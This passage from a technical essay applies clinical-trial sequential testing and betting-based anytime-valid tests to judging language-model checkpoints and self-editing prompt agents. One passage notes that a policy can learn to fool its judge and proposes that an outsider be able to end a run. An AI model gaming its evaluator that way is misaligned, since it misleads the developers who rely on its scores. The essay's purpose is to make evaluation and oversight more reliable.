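Collecting 200 human comparisons for each of 20 checkpoints means 4,000 comparisons, or about 330 hours of work at five minutes each. Labelling only every fifth checkpoint reduces this to 800 comparisons and about 67 hours. But in the invented run, the human win rate falls from its peak to below 50% within three checkpoints, so the whole drop could happen between labelled checkpoints. To catch such a drop with less human labelling, a team can have a stronger, unrelated judge grade every few checkpoints, and ask people to label at fixed intervals and whenever the two judges'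 results start to diverge.

The team should draw the labelled prompts at random. Most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier results didn't influence which comparisons people labelled, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Labelling only the prompts where the judge's verdict looks suspicious would find more errors but exaggerate the average bias.

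## Which methods from clinical trials carry over

Human labels can correct a biased judge, but they don't remove the errors that come from checking a run repeatedly and acting on the results. Medical statisticians have worked on those errors for half a century, and their methods control them under stated conditions. Patra and Jha stress in their review that a guarantee such as a 5% false-alarm rate holds only under the design it was built for. A training run meets only some of the conditions these methods require.

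### How a group sequential trial works

Pocock (1977), in *Group sequential methods in design and analysis of clinical-trials*, proposed dividing patients into equal-sized groups and, after each group, testing all the data collected so far. This was a compromise between testing once at the end of a trial and testing after every patient. He thought that trials of fixed size were hard to justify ethically, since patients may keep getting the worse treatment, and that testing after every patient was often impractical.

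At look $k$ the organisers calculate $Z_k$, the estimated difference between the two treatments divided by its standard error. They stop if $|Z_k|$ reaches a boundary $c_k$, and they choose the boundaries so that

$$P\left(|Z_k| \ge c_k \text{ at any look}\right) = 0.05$$

when the treatments are equally good. Many sets of boundaries satisfy this. Pocock used the same value at every look. O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979 a boundary that starts very high and falls. The significance levels for five equally spaced looks, which *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists, correspond to these values of $Z$:

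| Look | Pocock, $c_k$ | Pocock, level of the single test | O'Brien–Fleming, $c_k$ | O'Brien–Fleming, level of the single test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 2.63 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 2.28 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 2.04 | 0.0417 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop a trial early but requires a stricter final test. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, the final critical value is close to the usual 1.96.

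The choice of stopping boundary affects how large a trial has to be. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* replanned a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with three looks at the data. The plan using O'Brien and Fleming's boundary needed 702 patients and 393 events (cases where the disease got worse or the patient died). The plan using Pocock's boundary needed 838 patients and 503 events.

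### Looks at unplanned times

Both sets of boundaries assume that the organisers know in advance how many looks they will take and when. Lan and DeMets removed this requirement in 1983 with alpha spending, which divides the 5% allowance of false-positive probability among the looks as they come. Let $t$ be the information fraction, the share of the planned data collected so far. The organisers fix a function $\alpha^*(t)$ that rises from 0 to 0.05, and at each look they set the boundary so that the chance of stopping there for the first time equals the newly released allowance:

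$$P\left(|Z_1| < c_1, \ldots, |Z_{k-1}| < c_{k-1},\ |Z_k| \ge c_k\right) = \alpha^*(t_k) - \alpha^*(t_{k-1}).$$

Two common choices imitate the older boundaries:

$$\alpha^*_{\text{Pocock}}(t) = 0.05\,\ln\left(1 + (e-1)t\right), \qquad \alpha^*_{\text{OBF}}(t) = 2 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(1.96/\sqrt{t}\right).$$

Suppose the first look is planned at 20% of the data. The Pocock-type function allows a 1.5% false-positive probability at that look, and the boundary is 2.44. If the look happens at 30% instead, the function allows 2.1% and the boundary drops to 2.31. The O'Brien–Fleming-type function allows only 0.001% at 20% of the data and 0.03% at 30%.

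*Adaptive designs in critical care trials* notes that organisers do not strictly need to fix the number or timing of looks in advance. But *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* adds that the timing must not depend on the results. Organisers may move a look because a committee member is ill, but if they add one because the last result came close to the boundary, the error rate can exceed 5%. Developers break the same condition when they evaluate more often because a run seems to be nearing its peak.

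FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the US edition of a draft guideline on such designs from the International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug regulation between countries. The council released the draft for comment in June 2025, and Patra and Jha still describe it as a draft in a review that runs to October 2026. It covers trials whose organisers may change some feature partway through, such as the number of patients, under a plan written before the trial begins. Under the draft, a trial meant to confirm that a drug works should have few such changes, each with a clear justification. Drug companies objected that this holds adaptive trials to a stricter standard than ordinary ones, as Eglovitch reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026).

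### The treatment changes between looks

Even the most flexible of these trials holds the treatments constant. If the organisers plan to choose between two doses at an interim look, the draft guideline requires them to specify both in full beforehand. In a training run, however, the policy is different at every look.

To see what goes wrong, suppose a developer copies the trial design literally, judging each new checkpoint on 250 fresh prompts and adding the verdicts to all the earlier ones. The total estimates the average of the checkpoints so far,

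$$\bar w_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} w_t,$$

and not the quality of the latest one.

| Look | Long-run win rate of this checkpoint (%) | Average of the checkpoints so far (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 60 | 57.0 |
| 3 | 62 | 58.7 |
| 4 | 56 | 58.0 |
| 5 | 48 | 56.0 |

At look 5, the expected pooled win rate is more than four standard errors above 50%, well past either boundary, even though the latest checkpoint is worse than the starting model. Whether the boundaries are useful therefore depends on which question the developer wants to answer.

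### One frozen checkpoint, judged in batches

If training has finished, or the developer sets one checkpoint aside, the evaluation again meets the conditions of a trial, with the checkpoint as the fixed treatment and the prompts as the patients. Suppose the developer has 1,250 prompts in random order and judges the responses in five batches of 250.

| Prompts judged | Pocock, upper boundary (%) | O'Brien–Fleming, upper boundary (%) |
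|---|---|---|
| 250 | 57.6 | 64.4 |
| 500 | 55.4 | 57.2 |
| 750 | 54.4 | 54.8 |
| 1,000 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| 1,250 | 53.4 | 52.9 |

Under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, the checkpoint's wins must exceed its losses by about 72 at every look. That lead is very large after 250 prompts but modest after 1,250.

If a checkpoint's long-run win rate is 56%, the developer would need an average of fewer than 600 prompts under Pocock's boundary and at most about 760 under O'Brien and Fleming's. If the checkpoint is no better than the reference, the developer will usually use all 1,250 prompts, unless they add a rule for giving up early.

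The boundaries assume that the judge, its instructions and the policy's sampling settings stay the same throughout, and that the prompts are unrelated. They don't cover adding prompts because a result is nearly significant. The draft guideline warns that choosing the sample size from the estimated effect can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis doesn't account for that choice.

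Stopping early also leaves less evidence about everything else. In clinical trials, according to the guideline, this includes side effects and subgroups of patients. In the example, a category that makes up a tenth of the prompts has only 25 verdicts after the first batch, so its win rate has a standard error of 10 points. A developer who cares about medical or coding questions separately should set a minimum number of prompts to judge before the first look.

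### Whether any checkpoint beats the reference

A developer who tests every checkpoint during a run may want to claim that at least one of them beats the reference, and to say which. The simplest valid method is the union bound. If checkpoint $t$ gets a false-positive allowance of $\alpha_t$, then

$$P(\text{any false positive}) \le \sum_t \alpha_t,$$

however the readings are correlated. With 20 checkpoints and a total of 5%, each two-sided test runs at 0.25%. The reading must then be 3.02 standard errors from 50%, which on 253 prompts means 59.5% or more.

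The shares don't have to be equal, as long as the developer sets them before seeing any readings. A team that expects its best models late could give 0.1% to each of the first ten checkpoints and 0.4% to each of the last ten. If nobody knows how long the run will last, look $k$ can get a share of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$, since these shares add up to $\alpha$ over an endless run. But they shrink quickly, and by look 20 a checkpoint would need a reading of about 62% on 253 prompts.

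Using Pocock's or O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries instead would give the wrong error rate, because they are calculated for the correlations of accumulating data. Separate readings of different checkpoints have another pattern. If five equally good checkpoints each face Pocock's 2.41, the actual rates are:

| Data at each look | Chance of a false positive (%) |
|---|---|
| Accumulating, as in a trial | 5.0 |
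| Reused prompts, correlation 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Reused prompts, correlation 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Fresh prompts | 7.7 |

The error is small with five looks but grows as looks are added. For 20 looks, Pocock's constant is 2.67, and the false-positive rate would be 14% with fresh prompts at each look.

O'Brien and Fleming's stopping boundary makes little sense for a training run. It requires overwhelming evidence at the first look because a trial has data from few patients by then. In a training run, each checkpoint is tested on the same number of prompts, so the developer would be requiring a 64% win rate at an early checkpoint and 56% at a later one, even though both estimates are equally precise.

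A developer could estimate the correlations between readings from stored verdicts and calculate exact boundaries, but the gain is small. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the right constant for 20 checkpoints is 2.91 rather than 3.02, which lowers the required win rate on 253 prompts from 59.5% to 59.1%.

The pooled verdicts can still be used to test whether any checkpoint beats the reference. If none does and every look uses fresh prompts, the pooled verdicts behave exactly like data from a trial of a useless treatment, so the standard boundaries hold. Crossing the upper boundary shows that at least one checkpoint so far is better than the reference, but not which one. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) describes recent work by Imbens and colleagues on the same problem in experiments with many treatments, which compares a procedure that pools the promising treatments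 with one that tests each separately. Because the pooled test uses every verdict, it is attractive to a team that only wants to know whether its training recipe does anything useful.

### Whether the run has peaked

Stopping boundaries from clinical trials don't help find the point where a policy peaks. Crossing the upper boundary shows that a treatment works, which is a reason to stop the trial because patients in the control group are getting something worse. Training has no such patients to protect, so evidence that the policy beats its starting point is, if anything, a reason to keep training.

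The developer could instead test whether the latest checkpoint is worse than the best one so far. Because of the winner's curse, the comparison needs prompts that weren't used to pick the best one, or even a flat run will seem to be getting worse. The test is also weak. If the latest checkpoint wins only 47% of direct comparisons with the best one, a one-sided test at the 5% level on 253 prompts detects the decline about a quarter of the time.

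Correctly detecting that a policy has become worse doesn't show whether another thousand training steps would reverse the decline. Clinical trials don't face this question, because their organisers assume that the drug will work as well next month as it did last month.

### Futility rules and the constant effect

That assumption matters most in futility rules, which end a trial when it is unlikely to show a benefit. One way to build such a rule is to calculate conditional power, the chance that the final test will succeed given the results so far. With $Z$ the current statistic, $t$ the information fraction and $\theta$ the expected value of the final statistic, the chance of passing a final boundary $c$ is

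$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{Z\sqrt{t} + \theta(1-t) - c}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right).$$

Suppose a frozen checkpoint has a win rate of 51% after 500 of 1,250 prompts, and the developer plans an ordinary test with a threshold of 1.96 once all the prompts have been used. If the true win rate is 51%, as observed, the chance of success is 5%. If it is 54%, as the developer may have hoped when planning the test, the chance is 51%. Whether to give up therefore depends on what the developer assumes about the remaining verdicts, even though the data so far are the same.

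Both assumptions are at least coherent for a frozen checkpoint, because its underlying win rate is the same for past and future verdicts, but neither is coherent during training, when that rate can change. A policy that starts level with the reference and gains half a point per look has a win rate of about 51.5% at look 4 and 59.5% at look 20. A rule that projects the early results forward would stop that run as unpromising.

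Different futility boundaries can also lead to different decisions on the same data. The myeloma reanalysis used the hazard ratio, where a value below 1 favours the new treatment. At the second look, under the Pocock-type plan, the observed ratio of 0.88 was worse than the futility limit of 0.85, so the trial would have stopped after 335 events. Under the O'Brien–Fleming-type plan, the ratio was 0.87, better than the limit of 0.88, so the trial would have continued.

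The draft guideline recommends nonbinding futility rules, which the organisers may ignore. The organisers calculate the boundary for success as if the futility rule didn't exist, so continuing after a futility signal can't push the false positive rate above its limit. A binding rule lets them lower the boundary slightly, but the limit then holds only if they follow the rule.

Stopping for futility carries over well. A team short of compute can abandon a run for any reason, even a hunch, without making a later claim about another checkpoint less reliable, as long as that claim rests on its own valid test. If the team abandons a run wrongly, it misses out on a good model.

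### Checkpoints as arms of a trial

A multi-arm multi-stage trial compares several treatments with one shared control group. At each stage, the organisers drop the weaker treatments and assign the remaining patients to the stronger ones. Companies face a similar problem when they run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* applies the trial boundaries to these tests.

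Checkpoints fit this design once training is over, because they are fixed, the team can list them, and the reference's stored answers serve as the control group. A team with 20 checkpoints could judge all of them on 125 prompts, the best eight on 250 more, and the best three on another 250. The three finalists would each have verdicts on 625 prompts. This would take 5,250 comparisons, compared with 12,500 if the team judged every checkpoint on all 625 prompts.

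This saving comes with a risk of dropping the best checkpoint. If one checkpoint is 3 points better than 19 equal others, and results on shared prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the best one will miss the top eight after 125 prompts about one time in four. According to the draft guideline, trials that compare doses carry the same risk, because a very early look gives highly variable estimates and may select an inferior dose. Some of those losses would have happened anyway, since the best checkpoint often doesn't come first even on 625 prompts, but the team should still make the first cut lenient.

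The finalists' win rates remain too high on average, because their early verdicts helped to select them. According to the guideline, this holds even when organisers select on a related measure instead of the main outcome. A team that picks checkpoints by reward-model score and then reports the win rate on the same answers will have the same problem if the score and the win rate are correlated.

The design fits badly while training continues, because a run that is behind now may learn more slowly and finish ahead. Separate runs with different learning rates resemble trial arms, and many teams do stop the weak ones early. Doing so relies on the same assumption as futility rules, that the effect stays constant over time.

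### Training steps as doses

Drug developers usually test several doses before a confirmatory trial. They can fit a curve to the results, so that data from one dose help to estimate the effect of nearby doses. The number of training steps resembles a dose, because more training helps at first and later does harm. The formula that Gao and colleagues proposed for over-optimisation has a single peak and is in effect a dose–response curve.

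Fitting a curve to all the readings can give a much more precise estimate than a single reading. Suppose a developer takes 20 equally spaced readings, each on 253 fresh prompts, and fits a quadratic curve. In the middle of the run, the fitted win rate has a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 3.1 for a single reading. If the true curve rises by 6 points to a peak halfway through and then falls by 6 points, the fitted peak lands within two readings of the true peak about 95% of the time. Choosing the checkpoint at the fitted peak instead of the true one then loses less than a tenth of a point on average. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reading is much riskier, because a lucky reading can come from almost anywhere on the flat part of the curve.

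All this depends on the curve having the right shape. If a policy suddenly collapses, or improves sharply when the data changes, a smooth curve will be inaccurate on both sides of the break. Trials also give each dose to a separate group of patients, whereas each checkpoint is trained from the previous one. If random changes in quality persist from one checkpoint to the next, consecutive checkpoints will tend to deviate from the curve in the same direction, and the usual formulas will underestimate the error.

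The curve also describes only one run. In a dose trial, many patients take each dose, so the result applies to future patients. A developer who wants to know how long to train next time needs several runs with different seeds, because each run counts as a single patient. As with the over-optimisation formula, a curve fitted before the peak predicts the peak's location poorly.

The draft guideline says that an adaptive trial should generally not replace a proper study of doses. The equivalent for training is to use small exploratory runs to find roughly where quality peaks, then concentrate the main run's evaluations around that region. Because the developer sets the timing of these evaluations from the exploratory runs, it doesn't depend on the main run's own results.

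### Keeping the results from the people who run the trial

In large trials, an independent data monitoring committee sees interim results that the sponsor doesn't. This is partly for statistical reasons, but mostly because knowing the results can change how people behave. If doctors hear that a treatment looks weak, they may recruit different patients, and patients may stop taking it or leave the trial. The guideline describes such effects as "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for".

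The risk in training comes from the developers, since prompts and policies can't drop out or become discouraged as patients can. Developers choose the next learning rate, rewrite the judge's instructions and decide which runs to abandon. If they see every result on the confirmation prompts, they will end up tuning these choices to those prompts. A committee that releases only a decision reveals less than the Ladder, which still releases some scores.

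A small team can do this with a script that holds a separate set of prompts, takes the readings, and outputs only "continue" or "stop" to the developers. Even this releases some information, because if everyone knows that the rule is to stop at 60%, a stop reveals that a reading reached 60%. The guideline describes the same leak in trials, where someone who knows the rule can work out the interim result from the new sample size. It suggests rules under which a wide range of results leads to the same action, so that the action reveals little about the result.

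Developers still need to read answers to catch a policy that has learned to fool its judge. The guideline strongly recommends hiding the summary results by treatment group even in open-label trials, in which doctors and patients know who gets which drug. Similarly, developers can read any of the answers to the selection prompts while the confirmation results stay hidden. Someone outside the project should be able to see everything and end a run that has plainly gone wrong.

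### Early stops and overstated effects

In 2010 Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared trials stopped early for benefit with completed trials of the same questions. The estimated effects were larger in the trials stopped early, and the researchers concluded that such trials tend to overestimate benefit. Critics accepted that stopping early favours lucky results, but objected to the comparison because removing the lucky trials leaves a group of completed trials whose results are too low.

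Suppose a frozen checkpoint has a long-run win rate of 54%. The developer checks its measured win rate after 250 prompts and again after 500, using Pocock's boundary for two looks, which is 2.18. The test stops at the first look if the measured win rate is at least 56.9%.

| Outcome | Share of tests (%) | Average reading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after 250 prompts | 18 | 58.6 |
| Continues to 500 prompts | 82 | 53.5 |

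Both groups of tests measure the same checkpoint, but the tests that stopped early average 4.6 points too high and the completed tests half a point too low. The average across all tests is 54.4%, or exactly 54% when each test is weighted by its number of prompts. The critics were right that a summary of all the evidence should include the tests that stopped early. But a reader who sees only one result, and knows that the test stopped early, has good reason to expect it to be too high.

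A stricter boundary makes early stops rarer and more misleading. With two looks, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary at the first look is 2.80. Only 6% of these tests would reach it, and the average measured win rate among those would be 60.2%.

Statisticians have developed estimators that correct for early stopping, and under the draft guideline trial organisers are expected to plan for them. These estimators correct different averages. One finds the true win rate at which the average reading, over all the ways the test could have ended, would equal the observed reading. For an early stop at 58.6%, it gives 58.0%. The correction is small because the errors from early stops and completed tests nearly cancel in that average.

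Another approach is to find the true rate that would produce an average of 58.6% among early stops alone. That gives 54.0%, which is correct here. But the estimate is very unstable near the boundary. An early stop at 57.5%, about half a point above the boundary, would be corrected to about 42%. Under the guideline, organisers should examine an estimate's variability as well as its bias, and the main estimate is expected to have little or no bias.

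Neither correction applies directly to a training run, because both were designed for repeated looks at one treatment. In the earlier example, the policy had levelled off at a 57% win rate and the stopping threshold was 60%. If each look uses 253 fresh prompts, the reading that ends the run averages 61.7%. The excess over 57% comes from picking one reading out of a series, so a correction for accumulating data doesn't apply.

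Developers can also get a new estimate of the win rate by testing the chosen checkpoint on a few hundred unused prompts the same afternoon. Trial organisers usually can't do the equivalent, because a second trial takes years and may be unethical once the first has shown a benefit. Medical statisticians therefore have to get the best estimate they can from the data they have. For developers, bias-adjusted estimators are worth using mainly when good prompts are scarce or when people, rather than an AI, judge the responses.

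### Which devices fit which task

| Device | What it assumes | Does a training run meet this? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential boundaries | One fixed treatment and accumulating data | Only for a frozen checkpoint | Judging one candidate in batches |
| Alpha spending | The same, with looks timed independently of the results | Only for a frozen checkpoint | Batches of uneven size |
| Union bound | Shares of the error allowance set in advance | Yes | Claiming that a named checkpoint beats the reference |
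| Pooled test over checkpoints | Fresh prompts at every look | Yes, if the team has enough prompts | Showing that some checkpoint beat the reference |
| Futility rule | A constant effect | No, except for a frozen checkpoint | Dropping weak candidates after training |
| Multi-arm multi-stage design | Fixed arms, listed in advance | After training ends | Narrowing many checkpoints to a few |
| Dose–response curve | Smooth change of a known shape | Roughly, and mostly in hindsight | Locating a peak in a finished run |
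| Monitoring committee | Interim results stay hidden from those who run the trial | If the team arranges it | Protecting the confirmation prompts |
| Bias-adjusted estimator | A known stopping rule and one fixed treatment | Only for a frozen checkpoint | Estimating a win rate when new prompts or labels are scarce |

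## Tests that stay valid whenever one stops

Group sequential boundaries and alpha spending control the false positive rate only if the timing of the interim looks doesn't depend on the results. Anytime-valid tests don't need that condition, because they limit the total chance of a false positive across all possible stopping points.

### A bet on every comparison

The simplest anytime-valid test is a betting game. A developer can use it to test whether a judge prefers a frozen checkpoint to the reference. The null hypothesis is that the checkpoint wins at most half of the comparisons that aren't ties.

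1. The developer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Before each verdict, the developer bets a fraction λ of that wealth on the checkpoint.
3. A win multiplies the wealth by 1+λ, a loss multiplies it by 1−λ, and a tie leaves it unchanged.
4. If the wealth ever reaches 1/α, the developer concludes that the checkpoint beats the reference.

If the checkpoint wins a share $p$ of decisive comparisons, each one multiplies the wealth on average by

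$$p(1+\lambda) + (1-p)(1-\lambda) = 1 + \lambda(2p-1).$$

This is at most 1 when $p$ is at most one half. A useless checkpoint therefore can't produce an average final wealth above 1, whatever the bets and whenever the developer stops. A running measure of evidence with this property is an e-process. With $E_t$ for the wealth after $t$ comparisons, Ville's inequality then gives

$$P\left(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

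With α = 0.05, the target is 20, and the developer stops on reaching it. If useless checkpoints reached 20 more than 5% of the time, their average final wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible.

The 5% covers the whole game, so the developer can look after every comparison. An ordinary test offers no such protection.

A developer who doesn't know which of two models is better can play two games at once, one betting on each model. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) does this with human preferences and picks the model whose game reaches the target first. If one model is better, the chance of picking the wrong one is at most α.

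### How many comparisons a verdict takes

With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, eight straight wins are enough, since $1.5^8$ is 25.6, which is above the threshold of 1/α = 20. Each loss halves the wealth, so a checkpoint with one loss needs 10 wins, and one with five losses needs 16.

Over a long game, the logarithm of the wealth grows per decisive comparison by an average of

$$g = p\ln(1+\lambda) + (1-p)\ln(1-\lambda).$$

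With λ = 0.5, this is positive only if the checkpoint wins more than about 63% of decisive comparisons. If it wins between 50% and 63%, the wealth shrinks in the long run even though the checkpoint is better. The wealth has less than an even chance of ever reaching 20 if the checkpoint's true win rate is 60%, and at most a 16% chance if it is 55%.

Growth is fastest when λ is $2p-1$, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. The average number of comparisons needed is then about $\ln(1/\alpha)/g$. The table gives this number for four fixed bets and four true win rates among decisive comparisons.

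| Bet λ | Wealth grows if the win rate exceeds (%) | True 75% | True 60% | True 55% | True 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.1 | 23 | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks |
| 0.2 | 55.0 | 37 | 150 | shrinks | shrinks |
| 0.1 | 52.5 | 66 | 200 | 600 | shrinks |
| 0.04 | 51.0 | 160 | 420 | 940 | 3,700 |

Betting too much can keep the test from ever ending, while betting too little only makes it take longer. A bet sized for a particular win rate breaks even when the actual win rate is about halfway between that rate and 50%.

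A developer who can't guess the win rate can divide the starting wealth equally among the four bets in the table and add up the results. The total is still an e-process. When the bet that best suits the checkpoint would have reached 80 on its own, its quarter share is worth 20, which is enough for a verdict. Splitting the wealth therefore requires at most about 45% more comparisons than the ideal bet. If the true win rate is 55%, the verdict takes about 880 comparisons.

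A test that allows stopping at any time needs more comparisons to be as likely to detect a real difference. With about 150 decisive comparisons, an ordinary one-sided 5% test detects a true win rate of 60% four times in five. The ideal betting test also uses about 150 on average, but the number varies from run to run, and it needs about 220 for a four-in-five chance of reaching a verdict. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar drawback on real results. An anytime-valid test left five of nine pairs of neighbouring models on one leaderboard unresolved, while an ordinary test applied once left four.

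These tests don't need many more prompts than trial boundaries do. In the earlier example of a frozen checkpoint with a 56% win rate, Pocock's boundary needed just under 600 prompts on average. At the same error rate, the ideal bet needs about 510 and the four-way split at most about 720, and neither requires planning the looks or a maximum sample size.

Large improvements take very few prompts to detect. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison of successive models, the newer one won 82.6% of decisive comparisons. At that rate, a test with a bet of λ = 0.5 would have detected the improvement after a little over 20 prompts, including ties, instead of 256. But neighbouring checkpoints late in a run may differ by only a point or two, and thousands of comparisons may not be enough to tell them apart. The game also can't show that two models are equal, so the developer needs to limit how many prompts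 to use.

### Confidence sequences

A developer usually wants an estimate of the win rate as well as a verdict. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that an ordinary confidence interval has the stated coverage only at a sample size fixed beforehand. A confidence sequence gives one interval for each sample size, and with the stated probability all of the intervals contain the true value, so the developer can stop at any sample size.

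Betting games produce these intervals directly. For every candidate win rate $m$ between 0 and 1, the developer plays a separate game on the scores $s_i$ (1, ½ or 0), with wealth

$$E_t(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 + \lambda_i(s_i - m)\right).$$

If $m$ is the true win rate, every bet is fair, and this wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The confidence sequence keeps every value of $m$ for which the wealth hasn't reached 20. In practice, each value needs bets in both directions so the interval rules out rates that are too low as well as too high.

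For win rates near 50%, the table compares an ordinary 95% interval with a standard confidence sequence tuned to be narrowest at about 253 prompts.

| Prompts judged | Ordinary interval (points) | Confidence sequence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±15.6 |
| 253 | ±6.2 | ±9.5 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.9 |
| 2,500 | ±2.0 | ±3.2 |

An interval that stays valid whenever one stops needs about two and a half times as many prompts to be as narrow as an ordinary interval. But it lets a developer with a 60% target keep judging until the lower end of the interval passes 60%. A useless or slightly inferior checkpoint will rarely reach that point by luck. A checkpoint with a true win rate of 65% and no ties needs about 570 prompts to pass a one-sided version of this test.

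*CELEUS* (2026) reduces the number of judgments by using a cheap model to predict each result. It gets the proper judgment only for the questions where the prediction is most likely to be wrong, then corrects for the uneven selection. It reached a target precision with 54% to 62% fewer judged samples than other methods. A developer could use a small judge for the predictions and an expensive judge, or people, for the rest.

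The savings are limited because the pool of prompts is itself a sample. *CELEUS* widens its interval by an amount that depends on the size of the whole pool, not on how many prompts have been judged. If half of a 5% error allowance goes to this correction, it adds 4.7 percentage points on each side for a pool of 1,000 prompts and 1.5 for a pool of 10,000. Hsu and Shekhar's adaptive rules for choosing prompts did worse than random selection on some of their synthetic datasets.

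### PACE

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses the betting game to decide which changes an AI agent should keep when it edits its own instructions. In each round, a separate model proposes one edit to the agent's system prompt. The usual "greedy" rule keeps the edit if accuracy on a small set of questions goes up. PACE compares the old and new prompts on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It bets half its wealth on the new prompt for each remaining question, and keeps the edit if its wealth reaches 20 before the questions run out.

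The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Every round used the same 40 development questions, and 120 separate questions were used to audit the decisions. An edit counted as a false commit if the agent kept it but accuracy on the audit questions did not rise. In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the agent could remove for a large gain. In the other, no large improvement was available and the agent's answers were sampled at random, which made the scores noisy. The table gives the results on school mathematics.

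| Experiment | Model size (billions) | Edits kept per run, greedy | Greedy edits that were false (%) | Edits kept per run, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain | 1.5 | 3.4 | 42 | 1.0 |
| Planted gain | 3 | 3.0 | 30 | 1.0 |
| No large gain | 0.5 | 20.7 | 82 | 0.3 |
| No large gain | 1.5 | 15.3 | 72 | 0.3 |
| No large gain | 3 | 13.3 | 100 | 0.0 |

When there was a planted improvement to find, PACE kept it and nothing else in all five runs of each model. It also used about 18% fewer question evaluations than the greedy rule because it stopped as soon as the evidence was strong enough. When there was no planted improvement, the greedy rule's edits lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points, while PACE left it unchanged.

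The planted gain was easy to detect, at 57 points of accuracy for one model and 74 for the other. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions found it just as reliably. When ZayxShawn reduced the gain to 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them and the greedy rule captured all 18, although 17% of the greedy rule's edits were false. Moderate gains would be much harder to detect. Suppose an edit fixes 20% of answers and breaks 10%. On 40 questions it should have about four more wins than losses, but with λ = 0.5 it needs a lead of at least eight.

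PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run. If an agent tests 20 useless edits, the limit allows one false commit on average. ZayxShawn tried a correction for repeated testing, but it was so strict that it sometimes missed the planted improvement.

### Whether better decisions lead to better runs

Avoiding false commits doesn't guarantee a better final product. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested this on complete runs, with hypotheses and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own one-sentence instructions for 20 rounds. Each round produced four rewrites, and the greedy rule kept the highest-scoring one if it beat the current instruction. All rounds in a run used the same selection questions, and the researchers measured real accuracy on 600 held-out questions. The tasks were sorting questions by type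 (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

The table gives results for the greedy rule, averaged over eight runs. Inflation is the final score on the selection questions minus the accuracy on the held-out ones.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions (points) | Real gain, 256 questions | Inflation, 16 questions | Inflation, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
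| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Reusing 16 questions made the final score 13 to 20 points too high, while reusing 256 made it 1 to 5 points too high. On Banking77, runs with 16 questions appeared to gain 12.5 points while real accuracy fell slightly. Using more questions led to better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on the other tasks.

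Hu and Tang then replaced the greedy rule with three stricter ones, none of which produced better final instructions overall. With 16 questions, choosing a rewrite on half of them and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below the greedy rule on average, and a Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below. Both differences could be due to chance. A fixed-size paired test at the 5% level lost 7.4 points on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because it rejected nearly every rewrite, good or bad. The pooled comparison for the Bayesian rule had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 3.2 points, so the rule may still have a smaller benefit.

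PACE was tested only in a separate analysis of single decisions on fresh questions, where it helped. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average PACE decision raised it by 0.02. With 128 questions, both raised accuracy, and the greedy rule did slightly better, at 0.50 points compared with 0.43 for PACE.

In small exploratory runs, Hu and Tang also tried a betting test that adjusted its bets based on earlier results. On TREC with 16 questions, the test accepted no edits in three runs, while the greedy rule gained 15.8 points. With 64 questions, the test gained 16.0 points from three edits, none harmful, while the greedy rule gained 17.8 points from 13 edits, two of them harmful. On Banking77, where few edits helped, the test kept accuracy at its starting level, while the greedy rule lost 3.6 to 5.4 points. So a strict test is most useful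 when most changes are harmful and there are enough questions to recognise the good ones.

Reusing the questions may also have led the greedy rule to accept fewer edits. Once an instruction gets a high score by luck, a new one has to beat that score to replace it. When Hu and Tang drew new questions in every round of one exploratory experiment, the greedy rule accepted twice as many edits. The share of accepted edits that were harmful rose from 25% to 39%, and the final gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. These figures come from only three runs per condition, but they suggest that fresh questions alone don't prevent the greedy rule from accepting harmful edits.

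Other work reports better results from strict tests. *TAME* (2026), a unified treatment of acceptance rules, reports that an approach called SAGE ended with higher scores than the same optimizer with greedy acceptance in all 20 settings.

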